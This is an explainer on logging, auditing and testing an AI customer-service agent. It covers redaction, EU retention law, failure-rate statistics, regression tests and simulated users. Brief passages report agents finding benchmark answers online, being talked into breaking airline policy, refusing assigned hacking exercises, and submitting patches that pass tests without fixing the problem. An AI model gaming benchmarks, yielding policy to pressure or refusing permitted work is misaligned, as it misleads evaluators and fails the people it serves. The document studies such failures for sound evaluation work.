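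### Redaction can remove the evidence

Customers put personal details in their messages whether or not the agent needs them. Tool results add more, such as addresses and past orders, and the context repeats much of this at every step. Anyone who steals the log gets all these details in one place.

AWS recommends removing personal data before it reaches the log, and calls this the only reliable time to do it, because once a name is in the log, every backup, copy and search result may contain it too. But if a run fails because of something in the removed text, nobody can restore that text.

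Redaction can hide a tool fault from the log. If the agent looks up order 4471 and gets the record for order 4417, replacing both numbers with "[ORDER NUMBER]" makes the request and the result look the same. Redaction can also misidentify personal data. Kuan's package looks for common patterns, so it may miss a misspelled address or remove a harmless number that resembles a phone number.

A better method for diagnosis is to replace each value with a consistent label, so that 4471 always becomes "order A" and 4417 always becomes "order B". An engineer can then see that the tool returned the wrong record. To see that the two numbers differ by swapped digits, which might lead her to the cause, she needs the list that links the labels to the real values. That list belongs in a separate store. Under EU law, the labelled log still counts as personal data as long as the shop can use the list to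 identify people.

Hashes are a poor substitute for labels. A four-digit order number has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone can hash all of them and find the match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value, called a salt, to the number before hashing it. Kuan's package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of a tool call's original arguments. This lets someone prove later whether the agent used a particular argument, but an engineer who doesn't already know the argument learns little from the log about why the call went wrong.

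### What EU law requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The table summarises the three main articles on these duties, as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
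| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months |

The six months are a minimum, although other laws, especially those on personal data, can set a different period. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't require the fields listed above, and it specifies fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A provider could probably comply without keeping every prompt in full, but it might then be unable to explain a failure.

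These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect six days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date for such systems is 2 December 2027. For AI systems embedded in regulated products, Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. The shop's chat agent is probably outside these categories, but it might fall within them if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

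The delay gives the EU time to publish standards that explain how to comply. Data Protection Report notes that a company can presume it meets the corresponding duties if it follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, was a draft in 2025. Even a finished international standard creates this presumption only after a European standards body adopts it and the EU lists it. An operator can take ideas from the draft, but following it doesn't prove compliance.

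The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies to the shop's logs whether or not its agent is high-risk. It requires the shop to collect data for specific purposes, to collect only what those purposes need, and to stop keeping it in a form that identifies people once that is no longer necessary. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a shop that keeps conversations for 60 days to handle complaints has to be able to explain why it needs 60 days. If it later wants to use them for something else, such as training a model, it has to check that the law allows the new purpose.

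People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so the shop can store the customer's text elsewhere and put only a salted hash of it in the chain. When a customer asks for deletion, the shop deletes the text and the salt. The chain still passes the check, and nobody can work out the text from the remaining hash.

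### When a court overrides the deletion schedule

A court order can override an operator's deletion policy. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other plaintiffs in copyright cases wanted the logs as evidence of what the model reproduced. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days. Its duty to preserve new output ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

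In November 2025 the judge also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Most of the users in that sample had nothing to do with the dispute. An operator that promises to delete conversations after a set time should therefore mention that a court may require it to keep them. The orders are also a reason not to record details that nobody needs, because a court can't make an operator disclose text it never stored.

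### What to keep, where and for how long

An operator can keep most of the evidence without giving every engineer permanent access to every conversation, mainly by dividing the log between stores with different rules. One store holds times, versions, tool names, errors, identifiers and hashes. Another holds the text of requests, contexts, tool results and replies. The first store contains references to the text in the second, as OpenTelemetry recommends.

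Most monitoring needs only the technical record. An engineer who has to open the text gives a reason, and the system logs her access. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording such access in the audit trail, so that an auditor can also check who has read customers' conversations. Storing the text separately slows investigations and introduces a new kind of failure, in which a reference leads to expired text. The two stores should therefore share a deletion schedule, or at least record when the text was due for deletion.

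AWS suggests keeping detailed debugging logs for 7–14 days, operational logs for 30–90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. These are a vendor's rules of thumb with no data behind them, but it makes sense to set different periods for different purposes. The right period for full text depends on how quickly complaints arrive. A shop that deletes full text after 14 days will have lost the evidence if a customer notices a missing refund only on her next card statement. If the shop finds that 95% of complaints arrive within 45 days, keeping the text for 60 days would cover nearly all of them and leave some time to investigate. The AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so the 30–90 days suggested for operational logs would usually be too short for them.

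It makes sense to keep failures longer because engineers may need them to confirm a repair or find other cases with the same cause. The shop won't know about every failure by the time the text expires, and a lucky guess looks like a success, so it should also keep a random sample of the other runs. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a day and learns of 400 failures. If it keeps those and a random 1% of the remaining 9,600, its long-term store grows by 496 runs a day, about 5% of the day's runs. The shop has to choose the failures after the runs end, because deciding at the start of each run whether to keep its text would discard most of them.

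Keeping failed runs longer also affects some customers' privacy more than others'. The agent may fail more often when customers leave out details or write in a second language, so the shop would keep more of their messages for longer. To limit the loss of privacy, the shop can replace names and order numbers with consistent labels before moving a run to the long-term store, and delete the run once engineers have fixed the fault and no longer need it. Some records, such as those of a disputed refund, need to stay complete. The shop can restrict access to these records to the few people handling the dispute and set a date to review whether it still needs to keep them.

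## How does an audit turn logs into failure rates and test cases?

If the shop keeps its known failures and a random sample of its other runs, it can estimate a failure rate, such as the share of all requests that the agent handles wrongly. It can also build tests that a new version has to pass before release. Both begin with somebody reading traces, but a sample that is good for finding failures usually gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

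### Reading, naming and counting

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a general procedure based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several other organisations. A version for the shop might have these steps:

1. Draw a sample of runs.
2. Read whole traces and write a short note on anything that went wrong.
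3. Group the notes by cause, and define each group precisely enough for another reader to apply it.
4. Go through the sample again and count the runs in each group.
5. Turn each group into at least one test.

Grouping failures by cause is more useful than grouping them by symptom. For example, an agent might wrongly cancel an order in two runs, once because it overlooked a second order and once because it ignored the customer's answer. These failures need different fixes. A language model can suggest the cause, but a person should check it because, in most long runs, models don't identify the exact step where the agent went wrong.

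Auditors should group failures by what the notes describe, because categories chosen in advance can hide the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model graded each test conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It added notes to 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The grader had no category for these faults and filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, so someone counting failures by category would have tried to fix the agent's tone instead of the ordering process.

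Nobody can read 10,000 traces a day, so once the groups are defined, a grader can look for examples of each in more runs. Docent and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* are two tools for this. Inspect Scout imports traces from several common tracing products and compares the grader's labels with human labels.

Auditors still have to read traces first. Dubois and colleagues were investigating low scores on hacking exercises when they noticed that the agents were refusing to do the work in a few traces. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so they wrote a grader with four categories, from no refusal to refusal throughout.

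People miss failures too. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two readers independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so a single reader's count is probably too low.

### Why complaints give the wrong rate

An auditor can find failures quickly by checking runs with complaints, error messages or unusual requests. Dubois and colleagues also suggest checking runs that came close to a step limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. But the share of failures in such a sample is a poor estimate of the share in all runs, because the auditor picked runs that looked bad.

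Complaints also miss most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

The 79% is probably too high for a shop. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them from a summary of signals in each conversation. Two models agreed on 94% of the labels, but both could have made the same mistakes. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When newer models were tested on the same requests, they failed less often, but most of their failures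 were still invisible.

Complaints also over-represent skilled users. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), conversations failed 24% of the time for the least fluent users of AI and 64% of the time for the most fluent. The failures were invisible in 85.6% of the least fluent users' failed conversations and 22.1% of the most fluent users'. Visible failures therefore occurred in about 3.5% of the least fluent users' conversations (0.24 × 0.144) and 50% of the most fluent users' (0.64 × 0.779). An auditor who sampled from complaints would see a ratio of 14 to 1 between the groups' failure rates, when the real ratio was less than 3 to 1.

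Random sampling avoids these biases because every run has the same chance of selection. Its disadvantage is that reviewers mostly read runs where nothing went wrong.

### How weighting corrects a mixed sample

An auditor can get some of both advantages by dividing the runs into groups, called strata, and sampling each stratum at a different rate. Suppose 400 of the shop's 10,000 runs in a day led to a complaint or an error. The auditor reads a random 100 of these and a random 200 of the other 9,600.

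| Stratum | All runs | Runs read | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint or error | 400 | 100 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Neither | 9,600 | 200 | 8 | 48 | 384 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 88 | | 704 |

The weight is the number of runs in the stratum divided by the number read, so each run read in the second row stands for 48 runs. The raw failure rate is 88 out of 300, or 29%, while the weighted rate is 704 out of 10,000, or 7%. More than half of the estimated failures come from runs with no complaint or error.

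This estimate is rough. Finding one more failure in the second stratum would raise it by about half a percentage point, and the eight failures there are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 8% in that stratum. The overall rate could therefore plausibly be between 5% and 11%. The auditor can narrow this range by reading more of the runs that nobody complained about.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same method to check graders built with Inspect Scout. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged traces and 25 unflagged ones, then weighted the results. They needed the unflagged traces to measure how many problems the graders missed.

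### What it means to find no failures

Suppose the auditor reads 300 random runs and finds no case in which the agent refunded the wrong customer. If the true rate of this failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent issues no wrong refunds in 300 test runs, its failure rate is probably below 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 100 wrong refunds a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which is why OpenAI uses very large samples when it looks for rare failures. The auditor can use the same calculation to decide how many logs to sample. A random sample of 150 traces has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given failure that occurs in 2%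 of runs.

The cases used to calculate a failure rate have to be independent. Three hundred replies from 30 conversations contain less information than 300 separate conversations, because one misunderstanding can spoil every reply after it. For a similar reason, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated uncertainty by resampling whole papers, since its 65,704 pairs of items came from only 82 papers.

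The rule also assumes that the reader notices every failure. If the reader catches a fraction, the bound becomes 3/(n × fraction caught). Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a 5% failure rate requires about 75 clean traces if people read them and catch 80% of problems, and about 120 if a grader catches half.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When a grader does the counting, its mistakes change the rate. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of good runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The grader flags some real failures and some good runs:

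flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 6% of runs. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 runs.

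| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 312 | 78 | 390 |
| Good runs | 288 | 9,322 | 9,610 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The grader misses a fifth of the failures but still overstates the failure rate, because it wrongly flags 3% of the good runs, which are so common that this produces 288 false alarms.

Small errors in the specificity therefore change the corrected rate a lot. The rate would be 6.3% if the specificity were 0.99, and 1.3% if it were 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. (They treat a correct response as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity here.) If people had labelled 100 failures and 500 good runs to measure this grader, the interval would run from roughly 2% to 6%. Nearly nine tenths of the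 variance comes from the specificity, so labelling more good runs would help the shop most. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label is worth collecting.

The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 labelled cases per condition are too few for a precise corrected rate.

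The correction is unstable for a poor grader because its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. One of the graders that Mohl and colleagues tested, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for broken tools, had a sensitivity of 0.17 and a specificity of 0.92. This gives a denominator of 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the corrected rate by about 11 percentage points.

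If the grader flags nothing, the correction is no help, because it gives a failure rate of zero or less. In one batch of 100 conversations with the coffee agent, the automatic check that could block a release found no failures, while people found 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a blind spot of language models as judges, but their data point mainly to a fault in the surrounding software. The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, and never used the language model's grades. Before calculating a correction, an operator should plant a few known failures and see whether the check reports them.

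The correction also assumes that the grader performs equally well on the labelled cases and on the runs it later grades. Mohl and colleagues found large differences in grader performance between benchmarks, so a grader measured on clean requests may do worse on vague ones. The shop should therefore take the labelled cases from its own traffic. Labellers should not see the grader's verdict first, because it may influence theirs.

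### How reading logs has changed conclusions

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. Its creators used Docent to examine 1,634 traces from three of these benchmarks, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports several problems that the scores did not show. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser. Some agents took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, and got the same zero as an agent that gave no answer. One agent's instructions for τ-Bench Airline, a test with simulated airline customers, contained actual tasks from the test, so the researchers withdrew that agent's results.

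Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the same airline test with Docent and then checked each task by hand. In 25 of the 50 tasks, they found that the expected answer broke the airline's policy, the simulated user had ambiguous instructions, or the database or grading was wrong. Averaged over 13 agents, the chance of passing a task five times in a row was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 where they found no fault, which implies a chance below 2% on the faulty tasks. Part of the rise comes from how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the score whether or not they are faulty, so the result depends on the manual check.

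Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to measure how often a persistent customer talked the agent into breaking the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference an airline couldn't have seen from their similar test scores.

Even a leaderboard run by advocates of log analysis can have undetected errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated some of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results from its published logs. On the airline test, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent had scored 13 points lower than an agent built for that test. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. The grader therefore checked 98% of the specialised agent's runs but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's, and the leaderboard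 counted the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs by the same rule, the two agents tied.

Liu also found that 68% of the airline records listed actions the grader had taken while checking the result as if they were the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the log contained the complete correct sequence of actions. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed these errors and added warnings. Before drawing conclusions, an auditor should therefore check what share of runs the grader examined and which program wrote each line of the log.

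A grader can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. In March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a study of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide what changes their software projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written each one. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, and that the agents' scores would be about 24 points lower if a maintainer's approval were the standard. The maintainers rejected some patches for code quality and others because they did not fix the problem or broke something else.

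Maintainers are inconsistent too. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing the approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval scores 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

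The study shows that passing a program's checks is weaker evidence of acceptable work than it looks. The shop's program checks whether order 4471 was cancelled, so it would also pass an agent that cancels the order but promises the refund for tomorrow when it takes ten days. The study does not show that agents cannot write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

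### Turning a failed trace into a test

In one run, a customer with two open orders wrote "cancel my order pls" and the agent cancelled her lamp order instead of her kettle order. The table shows a test the shop could make from this run.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "cancel my order pls" |
| Starting state | Open, unshipped orders for a desk lamp (4471) and a kettle (4478) |
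| Rest of the context | Her earlier messages, with personal details replaced, and the new version's instructions and tools |
| Acceptable first response | A question about which order she means, with neither order cancelled |
| Reply to that question | "the kettle" |
| Acceptable end | Only order 4478 is cancelled, and the agent reports this correctly |

Deciding which outcomes to accept takes the most thought. An agent should not pass through a lucky guess, and the test has to supply an answer to the agent's question so that an agent that asks can finish the task. Liu mentions a benchmark for multi-turn tool use whose grader never examines the turn on which the agent should ask. The test should accept every reasonable outcome. For example, if an earlier message made clear that the user meant the kettle, the agent could cancel it without asking.

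The request should keep its original wording, including mistakes, except for personal details, which have to be removed. A language model asked to "anonymise" the message may also correct its spelling and complete its sentences, so it is safer to replace only the personal details, each with an invented one of the same kind. If a customer typed her name in lower case with two letters swapped, the invented name should have the same faults. If she wrote 4417 for order 4471, the invented number in her message should differ from the invented order number in the same way. A placeholder such as "[NAME]" is a poor substitute because real requests to the agent don't contain one. Comparing the two texts can confirm that nothing else changed.

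The test also has to keep constant anything that could change between runs, such as the date, the order database and the help pages. How much to keep constant depends on what caused the failure. If the model misread a passage, the test can supply the passage exactly as the log recorded it. If the search missed the passage, the test has to run the search again on a stored copy of the index, because the logged results would stay the same even after engineers repaired the search.

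*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, and removes secrets before storing the record. For each step, a developer can choose whether a test returns the recorded output or runs new code. In one example, an agent issues a refund equal to the order number. The test replays the recorded model output but runs the refund tool, so it fails with the old tool and passes once the tool has a refund limit. When every step was replayed, the test gave the same verdict on the faulty and the repaired tool, because the tool never ran.

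Such a test checks the repair to the tool. Checking whether a new model would request the same absurd refund requires running the model call as well. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, engineers at BMW and AWS, also hold the model's behaviour constant so that tests built on OpenTelemetry traces give repeatable results.

A test made from one trace checks only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51, and no test made from these recordings could have detected another 110, mostly because the recorded input never reached the changed code or was too far from a limit to be affected. An operator should therefore add variants of each failed request, such as a refund just below the limit and one just above it. The evaluation used only six incidents,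 all built by the researchers, and no real language model.

Before relying on a test, engineers should confirm that the old version of the agent fails it. If the fault appears in one run in ten, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They need a similar number of runs without the fault on the new version before they can conclude that it has become rarer.

### Past failures do not give a future rate

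Suppose the shop turns 100 failed runs into tests and the new version passes 90 of them. Its failure rate with customers could still differ from 10%, because the tests include only requests that the old version got wrong. Those requests are probably harder than average, and the mix of problems depends on which failures the shop noticed.

The result also doesn't prove that the new version is better. If the old version fails each of these requests only 30% of the time, it would pass about 70 of the 100 on a second try, unchanged. To compare the versions, the shop should run both the same number of times. It should also test requests that the old version handled well, since a change that fixes refunds may break cancellations.

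The two kinds of test set therefore have to stay separate. The collection of past failures grows with every audit and is used to check whether old faults have returned. To measure the failure rate, the shop needs a fresh random or weighted sample of recent requests. It should replace that sample regularly, because once engineers have fixed the agent's failures on particular requests, the agent will do better on those than on other users' requests.

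## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Before launch, the shop has no logged requests to sample, and even later its logs lack customers' answers to questions that only a new version of its agent would ask. A live trial would supply those answers but expose customers to the new version's mistakes. Many developers therefore test with simulated users, as do several of the studies of whether agents ask or guess.

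### How a simulated user works

Most simulated users are general-purpose language models prompted to play a customer. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), this design is popular because it is simple and needs no human data. The table shows what the prompt might contain for the customer with two open orders.

| Part of the prompt | Example |
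|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Cancel the kettle and keep the desk lamp |
| Known facts | Her email address and what she ordered, but not the order numbers |
| Persona | In a hurry, writes short messages in lower case |
| Rules for revealing information | Open with "cancel my order pls". Mention the kettle only if the agent asks which order. Invent nothing. |
| When to stop | When the agent confirms or refuses the cancellation, or after ten messages |

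The agent never sees this prompt. A program passes each of the agent's replies to the simulated user, which writes the next message. When the conversation ends, a grader compares the order database with the hidden goal.

A simulated user's goal can include a second choice. In one task from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle for a particular 1,000 ml one, and will accept a different material if that bottle is unavailable. A real customer might not think about the material until the agent says the bottle is out of stock, but the simulated user has the whole plan in its prompt and may reveal it all in the first message.

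Some developers take the opening message from a real conversation and simulate only the rest. This makes the first request realistic, but the answers to the agent's questions still come from a model.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. In 165 airline and retail tasks, 451 participants in the United States read the hidden goals and played the customers, with three conversations per task. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. In every conversation, the agent was GPT-5.2 and the same program checked the final database. The table compares the participants' messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

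| Share of the user's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try my email instead" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it did not remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

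The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 77.8% with the simulated user that produced the highest success rate. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators produced a higher rate than people did, though the typical overestimate was smaller. Four models trained specially to imitate people produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions, not to realism. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

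An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also grouped the tasks by difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of tasks in the group × gap between the success rates with simulated users and with people)

Separate groups of human participants differed from each other by 0.081 on this measure, or about eight percentage points. As a simulated user, Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from people by 0.086, only slightly more, but its behaviour was among the least human-like. A simulator can therefore produce roughly the right success rates without behaving like a person.

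The participants weren't real customers either. Someone who has to study a stranger's shopping list may forget a detail that a real customer would know, which makes the agent look worse. But the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well enough. This probably made the agent look better by removing some careless or confused people like those among real customers. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

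Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, so the success rate doesn't measure satisfaction. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations instead, it scored the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, so a simulated user's ratings are a poor substitute for surveying real users.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

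In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o, an older model, as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator and the agent at the same time could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

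The participants attempted 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. On average, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with US participants. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty, and in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

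The underestimate on the hardest tasks may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so it would probably have solved some of the "0%" tasks in further simulated runs. This can't explain the overestimate on moderate tasks, but that figure comes from only three tasks.

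The match also depended on who the participants were. The table shows results for those aged 18 to 34, with the calibration error in percentage points.

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

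Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The 50% average with simulated users was almost right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

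The study can't isolate the effect of dialect. It compared White participants who described their everyday English as standard with Black participants who described theirs as African American Vernacular English, and it didn't test the same message in two dialects. Still, a developer who relied on the default simulator would have missed that the agent served one group much worse.

Telling the simulator where its character comes from does not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers gave the character an Indian name and said it was from Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but when they gave it a Kenyan name and said it was from Nairobi, the error for Kenyan participants rose by 8.6 points.

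### Medical advice for the public

A trial led by the University of Oxford found a larger gap in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

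When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model.

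The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulation reproduced only a little over half of the drop from the models' own results to the participants' results. A developer who had tested with simulated patients would have learned that conversation makes the task harder, but would have expected nearly twice the participants' success rate. The models are now old and the participants were only imagining symptoms, so the gap may be a different size for real patients using current models.

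### What makes simulators more realistic?

The simplest way to make a simulated user more realistic is to prompt it to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt of one simulator, GPT-5-mini, so that it would reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed slightly less at the start, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A developer who needs a detail to stay hidden could leave it out of the simulator's prompt until the agent asks for it.

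Another approach is to train a model on the human side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced one such model, UserLM, which words its requests less directly than GPT-4o does and gave a more realistic estimate of how an assistant would perform on coding and maths problems. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation and UserLM wrote 90, while prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. (UserLM had an advantage, because some of the real conversations came from a collection used in its training.)

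However, UserLM sometimes claimed to be a customer service agent in τ-bench. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which trained simulators often copy human behaviour better than prompted ones but are harder to control.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tried to make simulated users both realistic and controllable. They trained a model on human turns, on users' explanations of why they wrote each message, and on 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements or not answering a question. The model's calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.174 before this training and 0.188 for GPT-5.5 as the simulated user.

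This gain may be misleading, because the human and simulated conversations may have involved different agents. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4–84.4% with three leading models as simulated users. But Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% for a GPT-5.2 agent, and the two papers' other figures for people also match. If the human conversations were with the older agent, part of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent, and a simulator that closes the whole gap is harder for GPT-5.5 to serve than real users would be.

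*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 as the agent in its own comparison with the human τ-bench conversations. Its method, CUE, learns how users behave from recorded conversations and turns this into instructions for any model. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people. RealUserSim takes its personas from real conversations, and PPol generates personas with a program designed to make them human-like.

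| Model playing the user | No persona | CUE | RealUserSim | PPol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 32 | 34 |

CUE helped one model, made no difference to another and made the third worse. PPol scored highest on one measure of naturalness with all three models, partly because its designers had optimised it for similar features, but its success rates were the furthest from the human ones. Developers therefore have to check a simulator's success rates against those of real users, however human it sounds.

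### Finding failures and comparing versions

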